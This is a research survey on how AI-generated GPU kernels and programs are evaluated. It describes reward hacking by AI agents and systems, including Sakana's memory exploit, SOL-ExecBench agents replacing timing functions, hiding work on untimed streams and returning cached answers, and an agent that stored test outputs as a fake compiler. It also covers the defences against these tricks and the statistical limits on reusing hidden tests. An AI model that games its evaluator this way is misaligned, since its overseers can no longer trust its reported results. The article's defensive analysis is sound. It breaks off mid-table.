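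However, most of the fall from 1.43x to 0.88x came from the fairer baseline. On short sequences of operations, switching the baseline to TF32 reduced GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests then reduced it to 0.85x. On single operations, the hidden tests reduced the speedup from 1.37x to 1.17x, and the TF32 baseline then reduced it to 0.90x. On a logarithmic scale, which lets successive reductions be added together, the baseline accounts for about 95% of the fall for sequences and 62% for single operations.

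The researchers also counted the tasks that each change affected. They counted a task as affected by the baseline change if at least one of the seven models lost half or more of its speedup, and as affected by the hidden tests if at least one model's kernel passed the original test but failed a hidden one.

| Tasks | Baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 single operations | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
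| 100 short sequences | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 50 complete models | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All 250 | 53 | 29 | 6 | 162 |

The hidden tests matter most for single operations, where returning the input or skipping a step is easiest. GPT-5.5 could usually write a valid kernel. On 98.4% of tasks, at least one of its five kernels passed every test, but the standard test ranked its shortcuts higher.

Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then read the source code of the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six. The researchers cleared two of these as legitimate code for a fixed size and counted four as hacks. When they removed the description of the test inputs from the prompt, the models wrote acceptable kernels for all four tasks.

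The count of four is open to question. One of the kernels multiplies the numbers in a row and stops when the running product reaches zero. Zero times any finite number is zero, so this kernel is right for every finite input and fails only if an infinity or an undefined value comes later in the row. The researchers also leave eight kernels that only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged out of the count, even though they describe these as incorrect algebraic simplifications that happened to stay within tolerance.

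A stricter tolerance would not necessarily have given a more cautious result. When the researchers tightened it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's share of correct answers on single operations fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. The speedup rose because the tighter test removed tasks with very long sums, where rounding errors in legitimate code are largest and the model's kernels tend to be slow.

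The study provides little evidence about systems that revise their code. CUDA Agent, which improves kernels using test and timing feedback, reportedly beats compiled PyTorch on at least 92% of tasks at every level. As the trade publication Diario TI points out, a single-turn experiment does not refute that claim. Feedback would probably produce better kernels, but it would also let a model adapt to the hidden tests.

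### Reduced precision

A candidate can gain speed by calculating in a format with fewer digits than the reference uses, then converting the result back. Whether this counts as cheating depends on the benchmark. Lin and colleagues treat it as an exploit, and it was the most common one they found, in 6.4% of submissions. *KernelBench-Verified* treats lower precision as normal practice and uses it in the baseline that candidates have to beat.

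The practical argument for allowing lower-precision formats such as TF32 is that refusing them gives up speed for unneeded precision. Chip makers build these formats for AI, and according to *KernelBench-Verified*, TF32 can speed up matrix multiplication as much as eightfold with negligible loss of accuracy when running neural networks.

The case against is that the candidate solves an easier problem than the reference, so the score rewards a change of format as if it were better code. The loss of accuracy can also be severe, depending on where the program rounds. FP16, another 16-bit format, cannot represent 2,049, so a kernel that adds up 5,000 ones and keeps its running total in FP16 gets stuck at 2,048. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, found that 13.8% of the machine-written kernels they could test for this kept such a running total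 where the reference used 32 bits.

Comparing outputs cannot settle whether the code is still correct, because a test may not even detect the lower precision. If a kernel rounds the 5,000 pairs from the earlier example to the nearest TF32 values, the errors mostly cancel. The total is typically off by less than one part in 100,000, which passes even at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

A precision plan replaces this guesswork with a rule about where a kernel may round. Under Shi's definition, a kernel that rounds anywhere else is incorrect, even if its output looks good. The rule can also count against a kernel that is more accurate than the reference. Developers of the open-source library Liger-Kernel changed one such kernel because of a rounding mismatch, which makes sense if users need a model to behave exactly as it did before.

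Reduced precision is a legitimate optimisation if the specification permits the format and the baseline may use it too. The second condition greatly affects the measured speedup. When *KernelBench-Verified* ran both sides in BF16, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x on short sequences, compared with 0.85x against the TF32 baseline. Matrix multiplication takes less time in BF16, so merging the steps around it saves a larger share of the total time. However, the model solved only 84.5% of these tasks correctly, down from 99%, even with a looser tolerance of 10⁻².

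### What the specification has to fix

A correctness score means little until someone has written down which inputs and input sizes the program must handle, how much error is allowed, how much memory it may use, and whether repeated runs must produce the same output.

The failure rate in Shah and Shrestha's audit depends heavily on which inputs are permitted. They examined 2,638 kernels that another system's own pipeline had accepted, and 39.5% failed checks that involve no tolerance. Most of the failing kernels returned an ordinary number when given an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result such as 0/0), where PyTorch would have propagated it. Without that check, the failure rate is 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha count the behaviour as a defect because each kernel claims to replace a specific PyTorch module. An engineer whose serving system guarantees finite inputs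 could reasonably ignore it, but in training a NaN is a useful warning, and a kernel that hides it lets bad data spread.

The specification must also exclude tasks that require no computation. *KernelBench-Verified* dropped three tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, for apparent speedups of 34x to 235x. These kernels would pass any correctness test, so only choosing better tasks can remove them. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had already repaired many similar tasks after the evaluation organisation METR filtered out 43, some because their outputs were so small that a wrong answer could fall within the tolerance.

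Input sizes matter because many bugs appear only at the edges of the data. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted a bug in a softmax kernel that affected only the leftover elements at the end of a row. The kernel failed none of 10 tests at regular sizes and 6 of 10 at irregular ones. Sarkar wrote the bugs himself, so his results don't measure how often real models produce them. But in Shah and Shrestha's audit, 18.1% of the kernels they could test at other sizes failed at those sizes. *KernelBench-Verified* deliberately keeps sizes fixed because the compiler can produce faster code when it knows, for example, that a loop has exactly 64 steps. Both approaches are sound if the kernel declares the sizes it supports and the serving system uses the reference program for all others.

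Requiring identical results from repeated runs would have caught Wafer's kernel, but it would also exclude some legitimate designs. For example, if threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, the last digits can change between runs. An engineer can allow this variation within a set limit, or forbid it and accept slower code. Repeated calls need a separate rule. One matrix-multiplication kernel in Shah and Shrestha's audit had a recorded speedup of 4.04x because it returned the same block of memory on every call, so a later result could overwrite an earlier one that the program still needed.

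Memory needs an explicit limit because a kernel can run faster by using more of it. In *KernelBench-Verified*, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. GPT-5.5's kernels saved memory on 82% of single operations but on only 36% of complete models, which are closest to real use. A serving system keeps the data for its users' open requests in the same memory, so a faster kernel that uses more memory can reduce the number of requests the chip handles at once.

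## Keeping optimised code from influencing its own score

A precise specification is of little use if the candidate kernel can change the test result. An evaluator has to run a kernel to check it, and the running code may be able to access the clock, the correct outputs or the file that stores the score. The trust boundary separates what the evaluator relies on from what the optimiser can change, and many evaluators leave their own clock where the optimiser can change it.

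### Sharing a process with the clock

The simplest evaluator loads the candidate into the test script like any other library, calls it and compares its output with the reference. The candidate then runs in the same process, or running program, as the timer and the reference output, and can affect both. An operating system gives each process its own memory, which other processes cannot normally read or change, but code inside a process has no such protection from other code there. In Python, the language of most such scripts, loaded code can replace another library's functions, so a call meant to read the clock may run the candidate's code instead.

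Running the candidate in a separate process removes much of this risk. The evaluator can send inputs and receive outputs while keeping the correct answers and the comparison out of the candidate's reach. Timing is harder to separate because the CPU sends work to the GPU through queues, called streams, and doesn't wait for the results. A timer that measures one stream misses work on any other, so an external timer has to keep running until the whole GPU is idle.

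Communication between processes also takes time, which can distort measurements of short kernels. *KREX* (2026), which describes a system for timing several kernels on a shared GPU, reports that forwarding a candidate's GPU calls shifted the median running time by 28 microseconds. That was 0.1% of the long test kernel's running time, but it would be almost half for a kernel that takes 60 microseconds. KREX assumes that candidates cooperate, so its accuracy does not protect against a candidate that interferes with the timer.

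The agent that writes the code must also be isolated from the evaluator. If it has a command line, it may be able to read or edit the evaluator's files without submitting a kernel. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that scoring functions must be hard for the models they assess to subvert, and considers the problem especially serious for agents that can write and run code. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for code-optimising agents, runs them without administrator rights and shows them only their own workspace, the kernel and some read-only files.

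### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to translate PyTorch programs into CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs, and then evolved faster versions. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported the company's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. The company also claimed speedups of up to five times over existing CUDA kernels, and released more than 17,000 of its own kernels. Sakana had already discarded some early results after discovering that the system was reusing answers from a previous PyTorch run.

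Outside users tested the published kernels and could not reproduce the speedups. On 20 February one of them posted on X that the system had achieved its 100x result by hacking the evaluation script. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result to reused reference memory. The memory set aside for the kernel's output still held the reference program's answer, so a kernel could pass without computing anything.

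Sakana AI apologised within days. In its statement, which Halfacree quotes, the company admitted that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, and had also found exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Clark (2025) wrote in the AI newsletter *Import AI 401* that the system had essentially "marked its own homework". According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report, Ha expected the real gains to be closer to 10% to 100%, or speedups of 1.1x to 2x, instead of 10x to 100x.

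The company had therefore caught one way of reusing PyTorch's answers before the announcement but missed another that was apparently closely related. Blocking a single exploit does little while the candidate code can still access the correct answers. Publishing the kernels helped more, because it let outsiders find the fault almost at once.

Sakana AI's researchers released a new evaluator, robust-kbench, in September 2025. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) first ran their revised system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50x to 120x.

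Many of these kernels skipped redundant operations or fitted the one input configuration that KernelBench tests. A trust boundary does not prevent this, because the kernels did it without touching the evaluator. Robust-kbench therefore tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, and measures its running time in more than one way. On the new tasks, the system achieved speedups of up to 2.5x, although some of its kernels lost performance at input sizes that the search had not covered.

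Lange and colleagues also used language models to screen kernels before running them. Three LLM judges, one each for compilation, memory and numerical errors, were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time on balanced sets of 30 kernels, where guessing would give 50%. Screening raised the share of working kernels among those sent to the GPU from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward passes (the calculations that produce a model's output). The judges save GPU time, but a search that submits thousands of candidates would get many bad ones past a judge with 73% accuracy.

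### SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, which appeared in March 2026, has more elaborate defences. Lin and colleagues started with 124 AI models for language, images, audio and video. A language model extracted 7,400 pieces of computation from these models, and the researchers selected 235 as problems: 94 single operations, 82 longer sequences, 33 low-precision kernels and 26 operations from production serving. Most problems come with 16 different input sizes. Before the release, they ran an optimising agent on every proposed problem and removed those where it could gain speed by exploiting an ambiguity in the task.

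Each candidate runs in its own process, so it cannot affect the evaluation of later ones. The harness, the software that runs and times the candidates, locks the chip's clock speed at 1,500 MHz to make measurements repeatable. It runs each kernel 10 times to warm up, then times 50 runs in each of three trials. Before every timed run, it clears the chip's cache by overwriting a 256 MB block of memory and copies the inputs to new addresses. This makes it harder for a kernel to recognise an input and return a stored answer.

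The harness also counts the program's threads, rejects outputs that the kernel has not fully computed, and checks whether the timing functions are still the originals. A language model reads each submission's source before the code runs, looking for patterns the automatic checks might miss. If someone proposes a kernel as a new baseline, a person reviews it first.

These measures keep candidates apart from one another but only partly separate the candidate from the evaluator. The harness computes the reference outputs separately, but then passes them to the process that runs the candidate. The candidate must also be able to reach the timing functions, since the harness checks whether it has replaced them. The harness therefore relies on detecting interference, and its designers have to anticipate each method.

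*KernelAudit* (2026) describes a tool for auditing kernel evaluators. The tool records the identity of the timing functions before loading the candidate. If it waited until afterwards, it might record the candidate's replacement as the original.

### The flagged submissions

Lin and colleagues ran their optimising agents on all 235 problems. The automatic checks and the LLM judge rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions (14.5%).

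| Type of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating in lower precision than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hiding work on a stream that the timer does not watch | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returning stored answers during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other, including hidden threads and skipping work after the first check | 29 | 0.7% |

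The last row is the remainder, assuming each submission is counted only once. Lower precision changes the task but not the evaluator. The other 330 submissions, about 8% of the total, affected the measurement or avoided work during the timed run.

GPUs can record a sequence of operations and replay it later, which saves the time needed to launch each one separately. In one case, an agent's kernel computed the right answer while making the recording, but the recording left out the real work. The kernel passed the correctness check and then finished almost instantly in every timed run. This may have been an accident, since a programmer could make the same mistake without noticing.

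Checking the outputs of the timed runs guards against code that passes with an answer left over from an earlier run, whether or not anyone intended it to. *HPCAgent-Bench* cycles its timed runs through several different inputs, so a leftover answer fails when the evaluator checks the output again.

The 14.5% figure counts what the defences caught, so it does not measure how often the agents exploited the evaluator. After each round, the researchers showed all valid solutions to the next group of agents, so an exploit that passed would also have reached agents who could build on it.

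Qu and colleagues ran a large search on SOL-ExecBench at Amazon and had to add checks during the search because their agents, all copies of Claude Opus 5.5, kept finding reward hacks. Half of the kernels are longer than about 7,000 lines, and the agents produce them faster than people could check them. Human review is therefore a realistic defence for a few finalists, but not for every candidate.

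### What the defences cost

SOL-ExecBench bans additional streams so that candidates cannot hide work on them. Streams also have a legitimate use, because they let independent operations run at the same time, so a submitted kernel may be unable to use every technique available to the baseline it has to beat. Lin and colleagues accept this limitation because large language-model kernels usually gain little from multiple streams.

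*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, also restricts streams, because its software cannot yet observe all of them reliably. Its evaluator gives a correct program no credit for speed unless it can attribute the work to the candidate's own kernel running on the chip.

Repeatable test conditions can differ from those in production. Amazon left the clocks on its chips unlocked, so they could run at up to 1,965 MHz. Qu and colleagues measured an average speedup of 5.30x on those machines, but only 4.47x when they used NVIDIA's official timings for most of the same kernels. Clearing the cache before every run can also make a test less like production, because some of a kernel's data may already be in the cache in a serving system.

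Rules against gaming can also exclude ordinary engineering. During Amazon's search, one line of kernels contained several versions of the code and timed them on first use to choose the fastest, as many standard libraries do. The team banned this as a reward hack. Replacing the timing step with a fixed table reduced the kernel's local speedup from 25.36x to 23.88x, though the search soon made up the loss. On another problem, a solution passed every automatic check, but a code review rejected it because it fell back on a library routine. The kernel that replaced it runs at 0.30 times the speed of the baseline.

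A less drastic approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. *KernelAudit* fails a candidate kernel when it can attribute a changed timing function to that kernel, but only records extra threads or lower-precision calculations. It also times the kernel with and without a forced wait for all GPU work to finish. A suspicious difference between the two times can stop the tool from certifying the kernel, but does not count as proof of cheating.

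Before reporting a speedup, the tool times two copies of the reference program against each other. If the machine is too noisy to show that they are equally fast, the tool withholds the speedup. When an engineer is only selecting candidates, a withheld result has much the same effect as a rejection. During training, however, repeated unfair penalties could teach a model to avoid a legitimate technique.

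### The speed-of-light bound

The hardware's limit on running time can expose some false scores without detecting how the candidate produced them. Arithmetic and data movement can overlap, so the slower of the two sets the minimum:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak throughput, bytes / memory bandwidth)

SOL stands for speed of light, the chip industry's name for such a limit. One SOL-ExecBench problem, taken from the language model Jamba, involves about 126 MB of data and 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion operations in total. NVIDIA's B200 chip can move 8 TB per second, so moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds, which is the bound because it is the longer of the two times.

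Lin and colleagues calculate a score from the bound, the baseline's time T_b and the candidate's time T_k:

S = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

If the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, the formula gives these results:

| Candidate's time (microseconds) | Speedup over baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1x | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33x | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67x | 0.83 |
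| 50 | 2x | 1.00 |
| 40 | 2.5x | 1.25, which triggers an audit |

A time of 40 microseconds should be impossible. It means that the candidate has skipped some of the work, the timing is wrong or the bound is too high, and the audit has to establish which. Qu and colleagues infer from their own results that the public leaderboard caps each score at 1. If so, an impossible time would earn full marks there unless someone investigated it.

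The same time saving raises the score more when the kernel is closer to the bound. Cutting 10 microseconds from a time of 100 raises the score by 0.06, while cutting 10 from a time of 60 raises it by 0.17. This is reasonable for genuine savings, because the last improvements are usually the hardest. But a false saving also raises the score more as the reported time approaches the bound, provided the time does not go below it.

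Checking a kernel's time against the bound cannot reveal a false speedup of 1.3x. Suppose a kernel takes 100 microseconds, but the timer misses enough of its work to record only 77. It scores 0.65, the same as a kernel that really takes 77 microseconds. The gap between the baseline and the bound is often much larger than in this example. Qu and colleagues report that a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on SOL-ExecBench's single operations and longer sequences, and about 38 times as fast on its low-precision problems. Even a false speedup of 5x would therefore stay within the bound on a typical problem.

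Some evaluators leave an extra margin to avoid flagging legitimate kernels. *HPCAgent-Bench* treats a time as suspect only if achieving it would require the kernel to move its data at more than twice the chip's peak rate. It also flags speedups above 2,000x on the CPU and 16,000x on the GPU, and leaves suspect results out of the score. If all of a candidate's results are suspect, the candidate receives a speedup of 1x.

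A very large speedup can simply mean that the baseline was slow, so those speedup limits may be less generous than they look. Amazon's best result was 1,062x in NVIDIA's official timing. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A limit based on the work itself is therefore more informative than a cap on speedup. KernelGuard also uses physical limits to screen competition entries.

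### When the bound is wrong

NVIDIA's tool for calculating the bound, SOLAR, uses the dimensions of the inputs but not their values, so it can overestimate the work when the inputs have structure. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, as in the earlier example, takes about 137 billion operations. If one of the matrices is diagonal (every number off its main diagonal is zero), about 17 million multiplications are enough. A kernel that exploits this can run in far less time than the bound for general matrices and still be correct. One of Sakana AI's original claims was a speedup of about 57x for multiplication with diagonal matrices, where a large gain is at least plausible.

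An auditor has to check the specification to decide whether the structure is part of the task, because the running time doesn't show this. If the specification guarantees a diagonal matrix, the shortcut is a good optimisation, but if the test data merely happened to be diagonal, the same code would return wrong answers in use.

The bound can also be too low to be much help. A real chip may slow down to stay within its power or temperature limits, so even a perfect kernel might not reach the calculated time, which leaves more room for false claims. SOLAR can narrow the gap by accounting for how much data fits in the chip's own memory, since data that does not fit may have to be moved more than once. The count of operations could also be wrong. If SOLAR has no rule for converting an operation into a standard form, a language model writes one, and SOLAR checks it by comparing its results with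 those of the original operation.

### Timing on someone else's machine

Catching a believable false speedup requires a second measurement that the search could not influence. For Amazon's search, NVIDIA made this measurement by running and timing the submitted kernels on its own chips. The agents learned only from Amazon's local tests and never saw the official scores. They could read the archive of earlier results but not write to it, so no agent could enter a score for its own kernel.

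On 11 November 2026, Amazon's kernels ranked first on all three public leaderboards it had entered, with an average speedup of 4.40x over NVIDIA's baseline on 209 problems. NVIDIA's site also accepted a kernel as correct for each of the 235 problems. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the kernels are correct on all inputs.

The local evaluator was less reliable, even without interference from a candidate. For a period, it accepted some kernels as correct after testing them on too few input sizes. When the team found the fault, the team demoted the affected kernels, and the best recorded speedups on some problems fell.

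NVIDIA's separate machines protect the official timings from anything an agent does on Amazon's computers. They give less protection against a submitted kernel that interferes with its own measurement. Amazon timed its candidates with the benchmark's public harness, so an exploit that worked in Amazon's tests might well work on the official site too.

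## Whether hidden tests survive repeated search

An evaluator that runs on separate machines can keep its test inputs secret, but each score it returns to the search reveals a little about them. An optimiser can use many of these scores to produce a program that does well on the hidden tests but no better than before on anything else.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack of this kind on machine-learning competitions. Entrants predict a list of hidden yes-or-no labels and receive a score for each attempt. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each label. On average, the surviving lists agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 submissions, the final list gets about 61% of the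 labels right. On new data it would get only 50% right, because the attacker has learned nothing about the problem.

Code can exploit hidden tests in the same way if it can tell groups of inputs apart. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) proves this for a search that receives only yes-or-no comparisons between programs. The attack pairs up the groups, tries favouring one group in each pair at the other's expense, and keeps whichever choice scores better. In his simulation, with 48 test cases in 12 groups, six comparisons can inflate the score by 14% of its full range without changing the program's true average.

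### The bound for k answers

Suppose the hidden test consists of n independent random inputs of the kind the program will meet in use. The search receives k yes-or-no answers, such as whether a candidate beat the best score so far. For a single program chosen before anyone draws the test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

P(|score − true pass rate| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

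This doesn't apply directly to the final candidate, because the search used the answers to choose it. However, k yes-or-no answers can arrive in at most 2ᵏ different sequences. For any given set of random choices by the optimiser, each sequence leads to one final candidate. The search can therefore end with at most 2ᵏ different programs, and this list of possible programs does not depend on the test inputs. The chance that the score is off by more than ε for at least one of them is at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a single program. Setting that total equal to d and solving for ε gives, with confidence 1 − d,

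|score − true pass rate| ≤ √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / 2n)

A similar calculation gives a tighter limit if the final candidate passes every test. A program that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent tests with a probability of at most exp(−pn), so with confidence 1 − d its failure rate is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / n. With 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, the two limits are:

| Yes-or-no answers | Largest error in the pass rate | Highest failure rate after passing every test |
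|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |
| 10 | 2.3 points | 0.10% |
| 100 | 6.0 points | 0.72% |
| 1,000 | 18.7 points | 7.0% |

The counting argument comes from *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), and Gallego applies it to code search. It holds for any optimiser, whatever its capability or aims, because it depends only on how many answers the optimiser could have received.

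The argument assumes that the optimiser learns about the tests only through the answers counted. Error messages, running times and leaked files would reveal more. The count must also include every answer that a parallel agent or an earlier project received, if the optimiser can read their results. A numerical score counts as several yes-or-no answers. An exact score on 10,000 tests has 10,001 possible values, so it counts as about 13 answers, and 100 exact scores allow an error of about 21 points.

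The formula is also valid only if the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the code will receive in use. It does not apply to a few convenient input sizes chosen by hand, even if they are well hidden.

### Revealing less

Answers reveal less if they are nearly always the same. Suppose an evaluator gives 1,000 answers but retires the test after the tenth "yes". There are then only about 2⁷⁸ possible sequences of answers instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the largest error falls from 18.7 points to 5.4. Dwork and colleagues use this idea in the SparseValidate method.

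Their other method, Thresholdout, lets an analyst work freely on one set of data and check each finding against a hidden set. If the averages on the two sets are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the method returns a noisy estimate of the hidden set's average. The noise ensures that no single hidden data point has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy. With n hidden data points, Thresholdout can answer a number of queries that grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of findings that fail the check grows no faster than n². For code, the visible tests could be the first set, and the more often a search overfitted to them, the sooner it would exhaust the hidden tests.

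Under Blum and Hardt's Ladder, the evaluator publishes a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With scores from 0 to 1 and a margin of 0.01, the published score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. The possible error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, which scores every submission, the error can grow with the square root of that number.

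Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition that had seen little overfitting, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard. They suggest that a hidden set may often survive reuse because people check only whether their latest attempt clearly beats their last one, which has the same effect as the Ladder. An automatic search that keeps any improvement, however small, loses this protection, but requiring a minimum gain would restore it.

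Running agents in parallel can increase the amount of hidden data the Ladder needs. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that this amount grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. A hundred agents that share their results, each with its own Ladder, need as much hidden data as one entrant with a hundred accounts. Using a single Ladder for the whole search avoids this increase.

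Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman studied methods that must accurately answer every query about what fraction of all possible data has some property, using a hidden sample of size n. They proved that no efficient method can answer roughly n³ such queries when each may depend on earlier answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered this limit to about n², close to the number that known methods can handle. In its proof, an attacker uses the answers to reconstruct the hidden sample, then submits a query for which the sample is misleading.

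The proof assumes that the data has many dimensions, that the attacker knows the distribution, and that one-way functions exist, as most cryptography requires. An optimiser may well know the distribution, since a kernel task often includes the code that generates the test inputs. But with n = 10,000, n² is 100 million, far more than the thousands of candidates in a typical code search. The Ladder avoids the result because it reports only the best score so far instead of answering every query.

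For many kernels, an evaluator can do better still by drawing new random inputs for every candidate. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 new inputs for each, the largest error across all of them is √(ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) / 20,000), or 2.3 points, the same as for 10 answers on a reused test. This works only if the evaluator can generate as many new cases as it needs, which isn't possible with hand-written tests or input settings that have only a few possible values.

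### Gains that disappear outside the test

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), researchers at the company Weco AI measured how often optimised code improves a public score without improving a more realistic, private one. They ran agents based on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps per task, showing them only the public score. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a complete model that used the kernel. On 10 problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a small set of test cases and the private score used the full set.

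The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private one did not. By this measure, 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench were hacks. The gap between the success rates on the public and private scores widened as the search continued, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

Each model ran in five configurations. One had no reviews, and the other four asked the agent to review its own work for signs of hacking, either after a random 10%, 15% or 20% of steps or after every improvement. On KernelBench, the hacking rate was 78.5% without reviews, 61.5% with reviews after 15% of steps, and 59.1% after every improvement. Reviews after 10% or 20% of steps did not help, so the benefit at 15% may be chance. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every improvement raised the hacking rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

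The KernelBench figures probably overstate how often the agents exploited the test. If an operation takes 1% of training time, even a perfect kernel can speed up training by only about 1%, and ordinary timing noise can turn that into a measured loss. A kernel can also compute the right output but block the calculation of gradients, which training needs, so it works on its own but fails in the private test.

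Asking an agent to review its work does not change the score that drives the search. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects on hidden results instead. The system rewrites an optimising agent's code and runs each new version on a set of tasks. The agent sees public scores while it works, but the system keeps a rewrite only if the average private grade improves. In eight days, the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the average private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

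Using the same private tasks for every rewrite can leak a lot of information, and Srikanth and colleagues accept that the private grades alone cannot show that the gains generalise. So they tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks that the search had not used. It did at least as well on all four as an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years.

The researchers also measured reward hacking on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training task. The original agent hacked in 55% of cases, the final agent in 32%, and the engineers' agent in 39%. The final agent therefore hacked in about nine fewer cases than the original and three fewer than the engineers' agent. Among other changes, the system had added a reminder to the agent's prompts that a private test would score the work, but the researchers do not know which changes reduced the hacking.

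The final agent also included a patch for a private scoring script that crashed whenever a test case failed. The patch was useful, but it means the code under test could affect how a hidden test ran, which breaks an assumption of the bound.

### Larger programs

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, extended the earlier study to whole programs. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows in separate queries, while a held-out test does both in one. The reward-hacking gap is

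Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that a program passes, and s_test is the share of held-out tests.

Every leading model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and held-out scores grew by 27 to 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Stronger models had smaller gaps, although evidence from other tests of capability is mixed. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became more severe.

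In the most blatant case, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

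Letting agents see tests that combined features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler task.

The gap may reflect incomplete engineering more than hacking. Suppose three features of a database each work correctly in 90% of situations, and their failures are independent. Tests of single features then pass 90% of the time, but tests that need all three pass only 73% of the time. This 17-point gap appears even though the programmer didn't try to exploit the tests.

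Much of SpecBench's evidence supports this explanation. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but did not share the information they needed to work together, and Zhao and colleagues agree that this is not deliberate hacking. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had relied on a well-known test suite that contains only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues also call this reward hacking, but it seems better described as an ordinary gap in testing.

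However, the written specification requires everything in the held-out tests, and a reference program passes both suites. The visible score therefore overstates how well the agents' programs meet the specification, whatever the cause. The gap between the visible and held-out scores is a good measure of this overstatement but a poor measure of intent. EvilGenie likewise found that LLM judges detected hacking better than held-out tests did. Readers also need the held-out score itself, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

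### Kernels that recognise the benchmark

In a study of GPU kernels, Gallego addresses this ambiguity by looking in the code for the cause of each failure. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 optimised kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple chip. Each search ran for 10 to 15 rounds and kept a new version only if it scored higher on the visible configurations (particular input sizes, for example). Gallego withheld one configuration per task and used it only once, after the search.

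In 53 searches, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting version on the visible configurations. In 16 of these (30%), the kernel either gave wrong answers or was less than 5% faster on the withheld configuration. Ten of the 16 were slower than the starting version there, and two gave wrong answers.

| Why the gain disappeared | Kernels | Example | Visible speedup | Withheld speedup |
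|---|---|---|---|---|
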